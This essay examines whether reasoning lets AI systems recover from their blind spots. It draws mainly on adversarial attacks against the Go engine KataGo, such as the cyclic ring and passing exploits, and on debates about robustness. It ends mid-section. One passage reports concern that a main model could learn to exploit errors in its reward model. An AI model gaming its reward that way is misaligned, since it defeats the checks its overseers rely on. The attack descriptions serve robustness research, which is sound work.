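# Whether general reasoning lets capable AI systems notice and recover from their own blind spots

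## The argument from reasoning, and the positions on it

A blind spot in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a class of situations in which the system is reliably wrong but remains confident. The best-known example comes from the board game Go. Programs have beaten the best human professionals since 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and KataGo, a free program, is stronger still. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to make KataGo fail, and it won almost every game. This second program did not play Go well. A team member who was a novice at Go beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player, then learned its strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help. So a program stronger than any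 human keeps losing in the same way to a plan that amateurs can carry out and that a human opponent would refute. People disagree about what this means for newer AI systems, which can reason in words about their own judgements.

### Terms

Average-case performance is how well a system does on typical inputs, while worst-case performance is how well it does on inputs an opponent would choose. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) described the Go result as worst-case robustness lagging behind average-case capability. David Wu, who first developed KataGo, similarly said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024) that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases.

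A program can have a low average error rate and still fail every time against an opponent who exploits a blind spot. Suppose that a blind spot B covers a share p of the situations a system meets in ordinary use, and that the system errs whenever it lands in B. Then B adds p to the average error rate. If p is one in a thousand, eliminating B lowers that rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, too little to notice. But an opponent who can steer every game into B can make the system err every time. Training mostly improves the average, so it does little to remove B. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved*, a forum post from early 2023, suspected a similar problem in KataGo. In Go, a group of stones survives only while it has liberties, which are empty points next to it. The commenter suspected that KataGo's network had learned a simple way of counting liberties that works in more than 99.9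 percent of cases but fails when a group forms a ring.

An input can be out of distribution, meaning unlike the data a system learned from, without lying in a blind spot. Slashdot's *New Go-Playing Trick Defeats World-Class Go AI, But Loses To Human Amateurs* quotes Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the attack, as saying that KataGo copes well with many novel strategies but gets weaker the further a game strays from the ones it trained on.

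A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Inference-time compute is the computation a trained system uses to produce one answer or one move. A reasoning model usually uses additional compute to write a longer chain of thought, while a Go engine uses it to search more. The engine's neural network suggests moves and rates positions, and its search procedure plays out possible continuations. The number of positions the engine examines before one move is called its visits.

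### The argument in premises

In February 2023 Pelrine's wins set off a long discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The argument from reasoning starts from a contrast that the user gjm drew there, in a comment on *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*. The Go engine KataGo, gjm wrote, had learned something that works most of the time but falls short of understanding. A human who lost this way once or twice would conclude that they had misunderstood something and try to work out what. KataGo lacks that sort of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, so anyone can exploit it over and over.

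The argument from reasoning turns this diagnosis into a forecast. If missing metacognition explains the losses, then a system that has metacognition should stop losing in that way. Laid out in steps:

1. A reasoning system can entertain the thought "my judgement is wrong here".
2. When the system is in a blind spot, something in the situation prompts that thought.
3. The system can then find which judgement is at fault.
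4. It can act on a better judgement while there is still time.
5. Therefore a capable reasoning system will get itself out of its blind spots, and the failures of engines that cannot entertain the thought tell us little about it.

(The forecast isn't gjm's. That comment urged great caution about extending the Go result to other systems, and added that language models arguably show the same pattern of shallow learning.)

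A system that can use language needs little else to entertain the thought that it may be wrong. Any chatbot can write "I may be wrong about this". KataGo can do nothing comparable, and this is the best reason for setting the Go result aside. The Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Frank Lantz interviewed for *Go Lives* in 2026, explained that KataGo is not told whether its opponent is human. When the opponent starts with extra stones, KataGo's evaluation shows that it is behind by about 18 points, but the program has no process for working out why.

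The premise about prompting is much less secure. A blind spot is by definition a judgement the system is confident in, so the faulty judgement itself gives no sign that it needs checking. The prompt has to come from somewhere else, such as a conflict between two of the system's judgements, an opponent whose moves make no sense, or a calculation done by another method. Sceptics reply that all of these depend on the same network with the same gaps, and they cite KataGo's search as an example. The search looks ahead, which is a kind of deliberation, but the network that misjudges the ring of stones also chooses which lines to explore and evaluates the positions where they stop. Searching further can therefore repeat the error many times before exposing it.

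A commenter in the same thread, a player of about 3 dan amateur strength (a strong club player), made an observation that counts against this. When two groups race to capture each other and one has 21 liberties to the other's 20, a human knows who will win, although the race takes some 40 moves to play out. The human applies what the commenter called a theorem, that the group with more liberties wins, instead of reading 40 moves ahead. The commenter suggested that Go programs may be unable to find such theorems in fully correct form. Counting liberties gives a player a second way to reach the answer, one that doesn't depend on whether the ring looks safe. Much of the dispute is about how independent such second methods are in reasoning models. The sceptics' reply loses much of its force if the models have many of them, but it stands if their explicit reasoning mostly rationalises a first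 impression.

### Notice, diagnose, recover

The premises describe three steps, and a system can fail at any one of them while managing the others. Noticing means registering that some judgement may be unreliable, diagnosing means identifying which judgement and why, and recovering means doing something better as a result. These definitions don't require a view on whether machines have inner experience, because the steps show up in behaviour as, respectively, a stated doubt or a drop in confidence, a correct account of the fault, and a changed move.

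In Go, the AI usually fails to notice the danger in time. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group and then slowly surrounds it. Gleave and colleagues found that KataGo's evaluation reflects the danger only once the group can't be saved.

Sometimes a system has evidence of its own error and doesn't use it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's collection of annotated games, includes one in which KataGo, playing with 1,600 visits, put its chance of winning at 91 percent at move 248, below 1 percent at move 250 and above 99 percent by move 254. The estimate was below 1 percent at move 266, 99 percent at move 268 and below 1 percent again at move 272, and the group was captured on the next move. A person whose judgment reversed at least five times in 24 moves would stop trusting it and start counting stones, but KataGo's estimate kept swinging. The engine's own numbers contained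 evidence of a fault, and a system able to reason about them could have used it. The game therefore supports the argument from reasoning, but only modestly, because the ring may already have been lost by the time the swings began.

A wrong diagnosis can make matters worse. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start. KataGo opened the first game with a bizarre move. Shin noticed, and concluded that the engine was choosing moves to exploit him instead of the best moves. According to Morse, KataGo was not running in the mode that plays that way. Shin became too defensive, then overcompensated with too much aggression, and lost. An opponent who knew that a reasoner could make this mistake could play strange moves on purpose, which is one way reasoning opens a new line of attack.

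Recovery can fail even after a correct diagnosis. A Go player who sees exactly why the ring is dead, but sees it one move too late, still loses it. The player has to move, but many other settings allow a system to abstain, by declining to answer or asking for help, when its answer would be unreliable. Noticing the problem is then most of what the system has to do, since it need not work out what has gone wrong. The drawback is false alarms. A system that stops whenever something looks odd is of little use, and anyone who can create odd inputs can stop it at will.

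The chances of failure at each step also compound. If each of the three steps succeeds nine times in ten, given that the one before it has succeeded, the whole chain succeeds about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). That would be a large gain on average. But an opponent looks for the situations where the chain is least likely to succeed, and one unreliable step is enough to make success unlikely. Reasoning can therefore reduce the average error without improving the worst case at all, and the same is true of improvements in Go.

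The 2023 discussion often failed to separate recovery within an episode from learning between episodes, where an episode is one game, conversation or task. Recovery within an episode means changing course before the damage is done. Learning between episodes means not falling for the same thing next time. A commenter on the LessWrong post was describing learning between episodes when they named memory as the important difference between humans and Go engines. Human experts who lose to a strategy will remember it or hear about it, the commenter argued, while an engine will keep losing to it until someone retrains it. Shin's comeback is also an example of learning between episodes, since he resolved after the first game to steer for a calm endgame and won the next two.

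Language models usually start each conversation with the same weights (the numbers set in training), and a chain of thought is lost unless the surrounding software saves it. A model could therefore use reasoning to correct for a blind spot in one conversation and still make the same mistake in the next.

The human in gjm's comparison has also already lost a game or two, which is external evidence that something is wrong. Self-correction in the strict sense, finding and repairing one's own error without being told that there is one, is harder, and outside games there is often no clear loss to reveal the error. The fact that people rethink after a defeat does not show that they, or a machine, would have caught the error before it.

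### What people concluded from the Go result

Vanessa Kosoy, the AI alignment researcher who started the LessWrong discussion, took Pelrine's win as some evidence against the scaling hypothesis, the view that deep learning needs little more than larger models, more data and more computation to reach general intelligence. Kosoy was surprised that a person could learn the attack without enormous effort, though not that an attack existed. Kosoy could believe that some extremely weird strategy would defeat a Go professional, perhaps by causing a seizure, but found it hard to believe that another human could easily learn one. A professional who did fall for a trick probably wouldn't fall for it twice, whereas the only known way to protect an engine was to have it play many games against the attack, after which attackers could find another. Kosoy later described the lack of robustness as inconclusive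 evidence that deep learning is qualitatively worse than human intelligence in some respect. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was less guarded in *David beats Go-liath*, grouping the defeat with the troubles of driverless cars and the wilder errors of chatbots as failures to apply knowledge to new circumstances.

The main objection to Kosoy was that the comparison with humans is unfair, because nobody can freeze a professional and replay the same game millions of times. One commenter imagined doing this with a time machine while a second player studied the results, and wrote that the second player might or might not find a reliable oversight that the professional had never noticed. Another pointed out that the attacking program had trained against a faithful copy of KataGo, at gradually stronger settings and for as long as it needed, and that no one has ever run such a search on a human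 mind. Con artists and stage magicians were suggested as people who do something partly similar by hand. The reply was that people have every incentive to find such tricks against one another, yet no magician wins at Go by playing odd moves. KataGo's mistake was also crude, and another participant thought no human past the beginner stage would make it.

The objection does show that the lack of any known trick of this kind against human professionals is only weak evidence that none exists, since nobody has been able to look properly. But it is no reason to worry less about AI systems. Attackers can query a copy of a released model as often as they like, so the "unfair" test is the normal condition of use for software. This could change for systems that retrain themselves continually. A participant in a related discussion that summer argued that such systems would change too quickly for anyone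 to run a slow search against them. That protection would come from learning between episodes rather than from reasoning within one.

FAR AI, the non-profit research organisation that Gleave runs in Berkeley, California, drew a much more general conclusion. Its essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that machine learning systems are exploitable by default. It says that a moderately resourced adversary can probably defeat any current system that does a non-trivial task, and that, to the organisation's knowledge, none had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Go was meant to be a hard test of that thesis, because Go systems are designed to resist opponents and search would find perfect play if it could run without limit. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, also calls Go a favourable domain for robustness. The reasoning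 is that if robustness fails in Go, it should also fail in messier domains. Gleave told Scientific American in 2024 that if the problem can't be solved in so simple a domain, there is little near-term prospect of patching similar weaknesses in chatbots.

That inference has a gap. Go's narrowness makes it a favourable setting for robustness, but also leaves a Go engine unable to reason about itself. An engine's failure therefore shows that skill and search are not enough for robustness, but not whether adding self-examination would be enough.

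The FAR AI essay doesn't rule this out. It says that today's systems may have only a facsimile of intelligence and that truly intelligent ones may lack many of these faults. Its most optimistic suggestion is that general human-level systems may be naturally robust, even though neither generality nor human-level skill is sufficient by itself. It also cites experiments in which language models remained exploitable after heavy adversarial training (training on attacks), and results suggesting a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The essay gives a 20 percent chance that someone solves the problem before transformative AI, a 45 percent chance that it is solved afterward, and a 35 percent chance that it is never solved. "Solved" here means only that attackers can't in practice exploit systems to cause catastrophe. These are subjective estimates from March 2023, before anyone had released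 a reasoning model.

Others thought the flaw minor. One commenter on the FAR AI team's announcement called it a curiosity at best, a result of how a particular kind of network handled a particular shape, and said new training would almost certainly remove it. There was already some support for this prediction. The comment under *Go has been un-solved* reported that KataGo's developers had begun starting a few tenths of a percent of its training games from positions with ring-shaped groups, and that its evaluations of many such positions had shifted dramatically within two months. According to Morse, the obvious versions of the attack no longer worked by 2026 because the developers had trained KataGo on the positions it got wrong.

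Morse also believes that many other such weaknesses exist, most of them harder for a human to understand. The ring became famous because it was easy to understand. In the meantime, Scientific American had reported that newly trained attackers beat three Go programs with different defenses, one of which used another type of network. A long period without new discoveries would be little evidence that no weaknesses remain, since hardly anyone is paid to look for them in Go engines. One critic of the "curiosity" view doubted that people who hold it would bet at 1,000 to 1 that fifty researcher-years of searching would find nothing new.

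In all of these accounts, people both notice the flaw and fix it. Retraining shows that a known blind spot can be fixed, but it is not evidence that a system would find an unknown one by itself.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, accepted that the vulnerabilities were real but disputed their consequences. His exchange with Gleave concerned helper models, which developers use to train or check a main model. The standard example is a reward model, which learns from human ratings to score another model's answers. FAR AI worried that the main model would learn to exploit errors in the helper instead of doing its task well. Greenblatt replied that training corrects these errors. When the main model exploits an error in the reward model, people rate the resulting answers as bad, and the reward model learns from those ratings to stop rewarding them. On his view, exploitable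 helpers mean that developers need fresh human ratings more often. This is a problem of sample efficiency, or how much data training takes, which developers already have strong commercial reasons to improve.

Gleave largely agreed about that simple loop. He thought that, at worst, training would move from one exploit to the next and produce something useless but probably not dangerous. But he had two reservations. The amount of extra data needed might not be modest, since robustness could determine whether it grows linearly or exponentially. The loop also works only while human raters can recognize bad answers, so it stops correcting the system once the material is too complex for them to judge.

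He then offered what he saw as the best case for Greenblatt's side. A helper might learn to say "I don't know" when it meets an adversarial input, and other methods could handle those cases separately. He thought this was still a hard problem, but plausibly much easier than full robustness. In the terms used above, the system would have to notice the problem but not diagnose it. His concession narrows the dispute to whether a system can notice that something is wrong when someone has designed the input to look normal.

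### What each position predicts about reasoning models

Most of these views date from 2023, before the first widely used reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, appeared in September 2024. The predictions below therefore extend what people argued and are not forecasts they made themselves. The LessWrong thread does contain one explicit test for language models. A commenter wrote that a language model would count against Kosoy's reading only if it learned Go to a superhuman level and also recovered quickly from adversarial attacks. The commenter expected a model that had merely learned to imitate strong players to be at least as vulnerable as KataGo.

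| Position | Prediction about reasoning models | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Argument from reasoning | Longer thinking makes attacks fail more often, including attacks built for that model. Correct doubts appear in the chain of thought before the harm is done. | Success rates for such attacks stay flat or rise with longer thinking, or doubts appear as often over right answers as over wrong ones. |
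| Exploitable by default | Every model falls to attackers with moderate resources. Longer thinking raises their costs at most. | A model in wide use withstands a sustained, well-funded attack. |
| Something is missing from deep learning | Models fall for the same trick repeatedly, and one or two examples do not teach them to avoid the whole class. | A model shown a single failure avoids its variants from then on. |
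| Training will fix it | Known flaws disappear with retraining, and new ones become rarer and costlier to find. | After each repair, a new flaw is as cheap to find as the last. |
| Mainly a cost in data | Human correction keeps flaws in check at a tolerable price wherever people can judge the output. | The amount of correction needed grows out of proportion to the gains. |

Some of these positions can be true together. Longer thinking could help a great deal against everyday mistakes and clumsy attacks while a determined attacker still gets through. The argument from reasoning would then be right about average-case performance, and FAR AI would be right about the worst case. So the kind of attack used in an experiment matters as much as the score. A fixed attack is prepared beforehand, often against a different model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker works against the defended system itself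 and revises the attack after each failure. KataGo lost to an adaptive attack, and a reasoning model that resists a list of known attacks has not faced the same test.

If a model resists an attack because its developers trained it on similar ones, its success doesn't support the argument from reasoning. The argument gains support only when the model does better because it had room to think, while its weights stay fixed and nobody tells it that anything is wrong.

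## Go engines: what more search did and did not repair

A Go engine searches possible continuations before it moves, although it can't check whether it has misunderstood the position. Wang and colleagues call this search "simulation and self-reflection" and compare it to methods that make language models explore alternatives or criticise their own answers. Go therefore offers an early and unusually clean test of whether more thinking cures a blind spot, because experimenters can increase the amount of search by raising a single number.

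### The game and the engine

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones don't move once placed. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills the last one captures the group and removes it from the board. Players call a group dead when its owner can no longer prevent its capture, even if it is still on the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, so losing one very large group usually means losing the game.

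KataGo's neural network has a policy output (often called the policy network), which gives each possible next move a probability, and a value output (or value network), which estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Both learn from games KataGo plays against itself. The policy output learns to imitate the moves the search favored, and the value output learns to predict who won.

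The search builds a tree of possible futures, adding one position per visit. From any position where it is KataGo's turn, it follows the move *c* with the highest score:

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the value network's average estimate over all the positions searched so far beneath *c*, and π(c) is the policy's probability for *c*. S is the number of positions in the tree from the current position down, S(c) is the number from *c* down, and α sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves that the policy gives a high probability but the search has seldom tried. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same network to look for the move that is worst for KataGo. When its visits run out, KataGo generally plays the move it has examined most.

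Nearly everything in this procedure comes from the network. The exception is a position where the game has ended, which the search scores by the rules instead of using the network's estimate.

### A blind spot that a little search cured

Before the ring attack, Wang and colleagues found one that tricked KataGo into passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. The attacker learned to claim one corner and scatter stones through areas that KataGo evaluated as its own territory. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them before counting, but the computer rules that KataGo was trained and configured to use leave them on the board, so the empty points around them do not count as KataGo's territory.

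Without search, KataGo lost to this attack by passing in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent and predicted a win by about 134 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by about 86. The attacker's own network, which was far smaller, predicted the results of these games almost perfectly. So a neural network could learn to evaluate these positions, but KataGo's training had never required it to.

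A little search stopped the attack. The attacker's win rate fell to 15 percent when KataGo used 8 visits. It rose back to 88 percent when the attacker simulated KataGo's search accurately instead of assuming that KataGo had none. Even then, the attacker won only 8 percent of games at 16 visits, and at 32 visits it could no longer exploit KataGo.

Search probably defeats the passing attack because two consecutive passes end the game. A search that looks two moves ahead therefore reaches an actual result, which can override the network's confident evaluation. The argument from reasoning relies on this kind of independent check. The fix is less impressive than it sounds, though, because this attacker had trained only against KataGo without search, so it had no chance to find a passing trick that search would miss.

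### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues next added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The passing attacker then lost all 1,000 games. When they ran the same training procedure against the modified engine, the procedure produced the cyclic attack, the strategy of surrounding a ring-shaped group.

KataGo stayed frozen throughout. The attacker began as a small, randomly initialised network and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. During search, it used KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies. A beginner learns very little from playing a superhuman opponent, so the attacker started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win. Once it could beat the strongest version without search, the researchers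 increased that version's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits.

Training the attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU. Wang and colleagues estimated this was 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later raised the estimate for KataGo, which lowers the share to 10 percent. The gap in training games was wider, with about 1 million for the attacker and 57 million for KataGo.

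In one annotated game, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90 percent before move 10. At move 20 the attacker began building a small group that looked dead, and KataGo surrounded it with a ring of stones. From move 74 the attacker spent more than 100 moves surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo could have saved its stones at any point before move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often doesn't show that it is losing until one move before the capture. The attacker's estimates change more slowly and are less certain.

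This attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, 82 percent at a million visits and 72 percent at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so either could be off by about a dozen points. The researchers ran many search threads in parallel to finish those games in reasonable time, and this makes an engine slightly weaker at the same number of visits.

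Even with those allowances, extra search helped KataGo little for the computation it took. Increasing its search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 visits to ten million, cut the attacker's win rate by only about a quarter, even though the attacker examined only 600 positions per move. KataGo is already superhuman at somewhere above 128 visits, and ten million take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

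Pelrine studied the attacker's games and reduced the attack to a plan that doesn't depend on finely tuned sequences of moves. The player sets up an inside group, lets the engine surround it, then surrounds the engine in turn and makes the capture certain before the engine reacts. The player also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo that other people had set up. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and another engine, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since used the method against several more programs.

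The trained attacker did much worse against engines it had not faced in training, winning 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. The attack transferred better when humans played it, presumably because a person can adapt it to each engine.

Not every human win over KataGo is an exploit of this kind. Shin Jinseo's comeback with a two-stone handicap reportedly was not.

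### Why more search repeated the mistake

The averaging in V(c) causes much of the error. To use invented numbers, suppose KataGo has searched 1,000 positions beneath a move that will lose the ring. In 990 of them, the network misjudges the ring and gives KataGo a 99 percent chance of winning. In the other 10, the search has gone far enough to see the capture, and the estimate is zero. The average is still 98 percent. The search will now visit the capturing line more often and the average will fall, but it will still include all the earlier optimistic estimates.

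The search must first reach the capture, and the number of positions to check grows exponentially with depth. For example, if only two moves per turn need checking, a refutation 20 turns deep requires about 2²⁰ positions, or roughly a million, while one 24 turns deep requires 2²⁴, or about 17 million. In this case, an attacker who delays the refutation by four turns cancels out a sixteenfold increase in the defender's search.

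Wang and colleagues sampled games that KataGo had lost and counted the moves from its last chance to win until the capture. The average was 6.4 moves when KataGo had modest search and 8.4 when it had ten million visits. Even sequences this short are too numerous to search exhaustively. A Go player often has hundreds of legal moves, and a billion positions would cover every eight-move sequence only if there were about 13 candidates per turn. The search therefore uses the policy to discard most moves in advance, and the refutation can be among them.

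Extra search does improve KataGo's judgement, as Wang and colleagues showed. A higher win rate alone wouldn't prove this, since an engine that searches more might build fewer rings without judging them any better. So an expert on the team picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, each position being its last chance to win. KataGo found a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000.

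Those losses were to an earlier version of the attacker, which had trained only against modest amounts of search. The finished attacker had trained against much more, and its traps were harder to detect. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games it had won against KataGo at a million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits, around a hundred times what engines use in typical tournaments against each other. KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions.

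Unlimited search would fix the engine's errors with ring-shaped groups of stones. In practice, though, the attacker controls how much search the defender needs, and can increase that amount faster than the defender can add search.

The games that KataGo won give little sign that it had detected the danger. In all ten that the same expert examined, KataGo had built a ring or something very close to one. In four, the attacker missed a chance to win the ring, either immediately or with correct play on its next turn. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but mostly with moves it might have played anyway to finish a game it evaluated as winning. A much weaker early version of KataGo seems to have survived some related traps in a similar way, because it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some happened to protect the group. A lower loss rate is therefore weak evidence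 of self-correction without other evidence that the system detected the problem.

### Three attempts at a repair

Tseng and colleagues (2024, published at AAAI 2025) tested whether better training or a different network could fix what search had not. They tested each defence with an adaptive attack, training a new attacker against the finished engine. The correct defence is easy to explain to a person, and an amateur can carry it out virtually every time by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties.

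The table gives the attackers' results. Each share of compute includes the cost of any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

| Defending engine | Attack | Attacker's wins with less search | Attacker's wins with more search | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million | 10% |
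| KataGo, May 2023, seeded positions | Retrained cyclic | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, seeded positions | Gift | 91% at 512 | Drops sharply | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, seeded positions | Retrained cyclic | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more seeded positions | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Final-round cyclic | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
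| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Atari | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | No comparable figure | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

KataGo's developers made the first defence by starting some training games from ring positions. David Wu selected the first of these positions by hand in December 2022, and they made up 0.08 percent of the games. By May 2023 the original attacker no longer worked, losing all 50 of its games against a new network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved engine. It won 47 percent of games against that engine at 4,096 visits, with a slightly different version of the same trick.

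The pattern repeated a year later. Tseng and colleagues found two attacks on the December 2023 network, and in February 2024 the developers added positions from both to its training. The retrained cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65 percent to 3 percent, and the other attacker's from 91 percent to zero. But after another 293 GPU-days of training, an attacker that builds larger, oblong rings was beating the May 2024 network 75 percent of the time. That extra training took less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the defender, because the attacker started from an older one that already built rings.

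One of the two attacks on the December 2023 network, the gift attack, involved no ring. *Adversarial policies in Go* explains that KataGo gives away two stones for no valid reason and then needs to capture one stone back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a dead group of the attacker's comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. The network therefore had the information it needed to avoid the blunder but failed to use it. With enough search, KataGo usually avoids the gift.

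For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds, each training an engine against the latest attacker and then an attacker against the improved engine. About 18 percent of the engine's training games were against the attacker, far more than KataGo's developers had used, and the rest were against itself. Each new engine learned to beat its current attacker in more than 95 percent of games, though rarely in all of them, and it still beat the attackers from earlier rounds. The training made the engine slightly weaker at ordinary play, and at 4,096 visits it lost 66 percent of its games against the undefended KataGo it had started from.

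The defence still failed against new attackers. The ninth and last attacker won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained another attacker without exposing it to any of the intermediate engines, starting from an early version that didn't yet use rings. It developed its own ring-based attack, called the atari attack after the Go term for a stone or group that the opponent can capture on the next move. The attacker leaves many of its own stones in atari and gets the engine to build a large ring with weak links, then threatens one of the links. The engine should capture something, but it repairs the link instead, which fills one of its own last liberties and loses the entire ring.

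A human player would see all these rings as the same trick, and someone who could counter one could almost certainly counter the rest. The engine seems to have learned about each shape separately.

The engine's training did make search more useful, however. The atari attacker won 81 percent of games when the engine used 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Another new attacker, which opened its games by passing several times, fell from 91 percent to 5 percent over the same range. The original KataGo had still lost 97 percent of its games to the original attacker at 4,096 visits. Training on examples had apparently made the problem solvable with a moderate search, at least against attackers of this quality. This modestly supports the idea that reflection helps a system whose first impressions are only somewhat wrong. The two new attackers' failure at 4,096 visits doesn't prove that the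 engine was safe there, since the ninth attacker did well at far higher visits. Attack training also progresses unpredictably. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly started to win against strong search.

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo, like most Go engines, used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this was why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer from scratch to roughly the level of the best human players, and it won two of three games against professionals.

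The transformer was also vulnerable to ring attacks. The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. The attacker's compute share in the table is 467 percent mostly because the transformer had trained so briefly, so the figure is weak evidence that the defence worked. Retraining the attacker took 409 GPU-days, less than the 563 spent training the transformer. The weakness also appeared early in the transformer's training and showed no sign of shrinking as its play improved. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, in which an engine only faces opponents that play the way it does. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

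That possibility matters more now than it did in 2024. On 29 July 2026 KataGo made its first official release with transformer networks, which its developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against cyclic attacks. Some encouraging evidence comes from a different design, which mixes transformer layers into a conventional network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that this cut an attacking program's success rate from 70 percent to 24 percent. Such a result is better evidence of robustness if the attacker has been able to retrain against the new network. KataGo's seeded positions reduced the original attacker's success rate to zero, but the next attacker still succeeded.

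### How quickly extra thinking should pay

Any engine plays better with more search, so a drop in an attacker's win rate when the engine goes from 4,096 visits to ten million is hard to interpret by itself. Tseng and colleagues propose a measure called inference-compute robustness, the rate at which a system's results against an attacker improve as the system gets more computation per move. A system's overall score is its slowest rate of improvement against any attacker in the set considered.

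The baseline for judging whether more search helps only slowly against an attack is the engine's play against a copy of itself. One copy's search stays fixed while the other's increases, and the second copy soon wins nearly every game. If the engine needs a larger increase in search to beat an attacker than to beat its own copy, then extra search helps less against the attack than in ordinary play.

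None of the defended engines passed this test against the strongest attackers, because they needed more extra search to beat a strategy that amateurs can beat than to beat a superhuman opponent. They did fairly well against the gift and atari attacks, though these still caused blunders no competent human would make.

The measure would work as well for a language model that can think for longer before answering. It also shows why a result at a single thinking budget can mislead. The engine from the nine rounds looks hopeless against the atari attack at 512 visits and nearly safe at 4,096, while the original KataGo looked bad against the original attack at every search level that was practical to run.

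### What the engine has no means of doing

All of these results concern a system that can search longer but can't switch to a different way of reasoning. KataGo has no concepts it could put into words. A person can learn from one sentence that a ring is a group like any other and that its liberties need counting, then apply this to rings of any size. KataGo needed new examples for each variety. A language model may well have read that sentence, or could work it out, but the Go experiments don't show whether it would think of it at the right moment.

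KataGo also has no memory from one game to the next, so it did not learn from the million games the attacker played against it. Wang and colleagues chose this setting to match the common case of a model released with fixed weights.

Finally, KataGo does not model its opponent as different from itself. Its search assumes that the other side chooses moves the way KataGo would, so it does not treat 100 moves of terrible play, made while the opponent builds a wall, as a sign of a trap. The attacker did model its opponent, but not always accurately. It lost nine of the 50 games at a million visits, and the expert found that in five of those nine it had lost from a winning position after predicting KataGo's replies as if KataGo did no searching. When the researchers had it simulate KataGo's search as well, it found the right move in all five. The attacker's 82 percent win rate in these games may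 therefore understate how vulnerable KataGo was, since a more accurate model of the opponent led the attacker to moves that its own search had missed.

The Go results are therefore evidence against the idea that a system can escape a blind spot just by spending more computation on the same judgements. They don't show what concepts, memory or a theory of the opponent would add.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that an engine could gain something like the memory by updating itself during play as an attacker tries to learn its weaknesses. They leave testing this to future work. The closest test is the retrained attacker from late 2023, which practised against a series of KataGo networks as the developers released them over several months. The updates didn't protect KataGo, but it was not yet training on that attacker's games. Once it was, the attacker's win rate dropped faster than the original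 attacker's had after the first seeded positions.

The compute requirements also look promising for such a defence. Over the nine rounds, learning to beat the attackers took 282 GPU-days, and finding new attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. An engine that learned from each defeat could force attackers to keep searching for new attacks, which takes far more compute than learning to beat them. It would still have to lose some games first, which is tolerable in Go, and its opponents would gain some control over what it learned.

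## Experiments on people: how well humans detect their own blind spots

Unlike KataGo, people can put a concept into words, remember a lost game and form a theory of their opponent. People are the argument from reasoning's proof that a reasoner can notice a blind spot and recover from it. Amateurs easily beat the program that beats KataGo, but that program was trained to fool KataGo, not people. A fairer test would use errors that people make reliably and with confidence.

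### Chess experts who thought they were still looking

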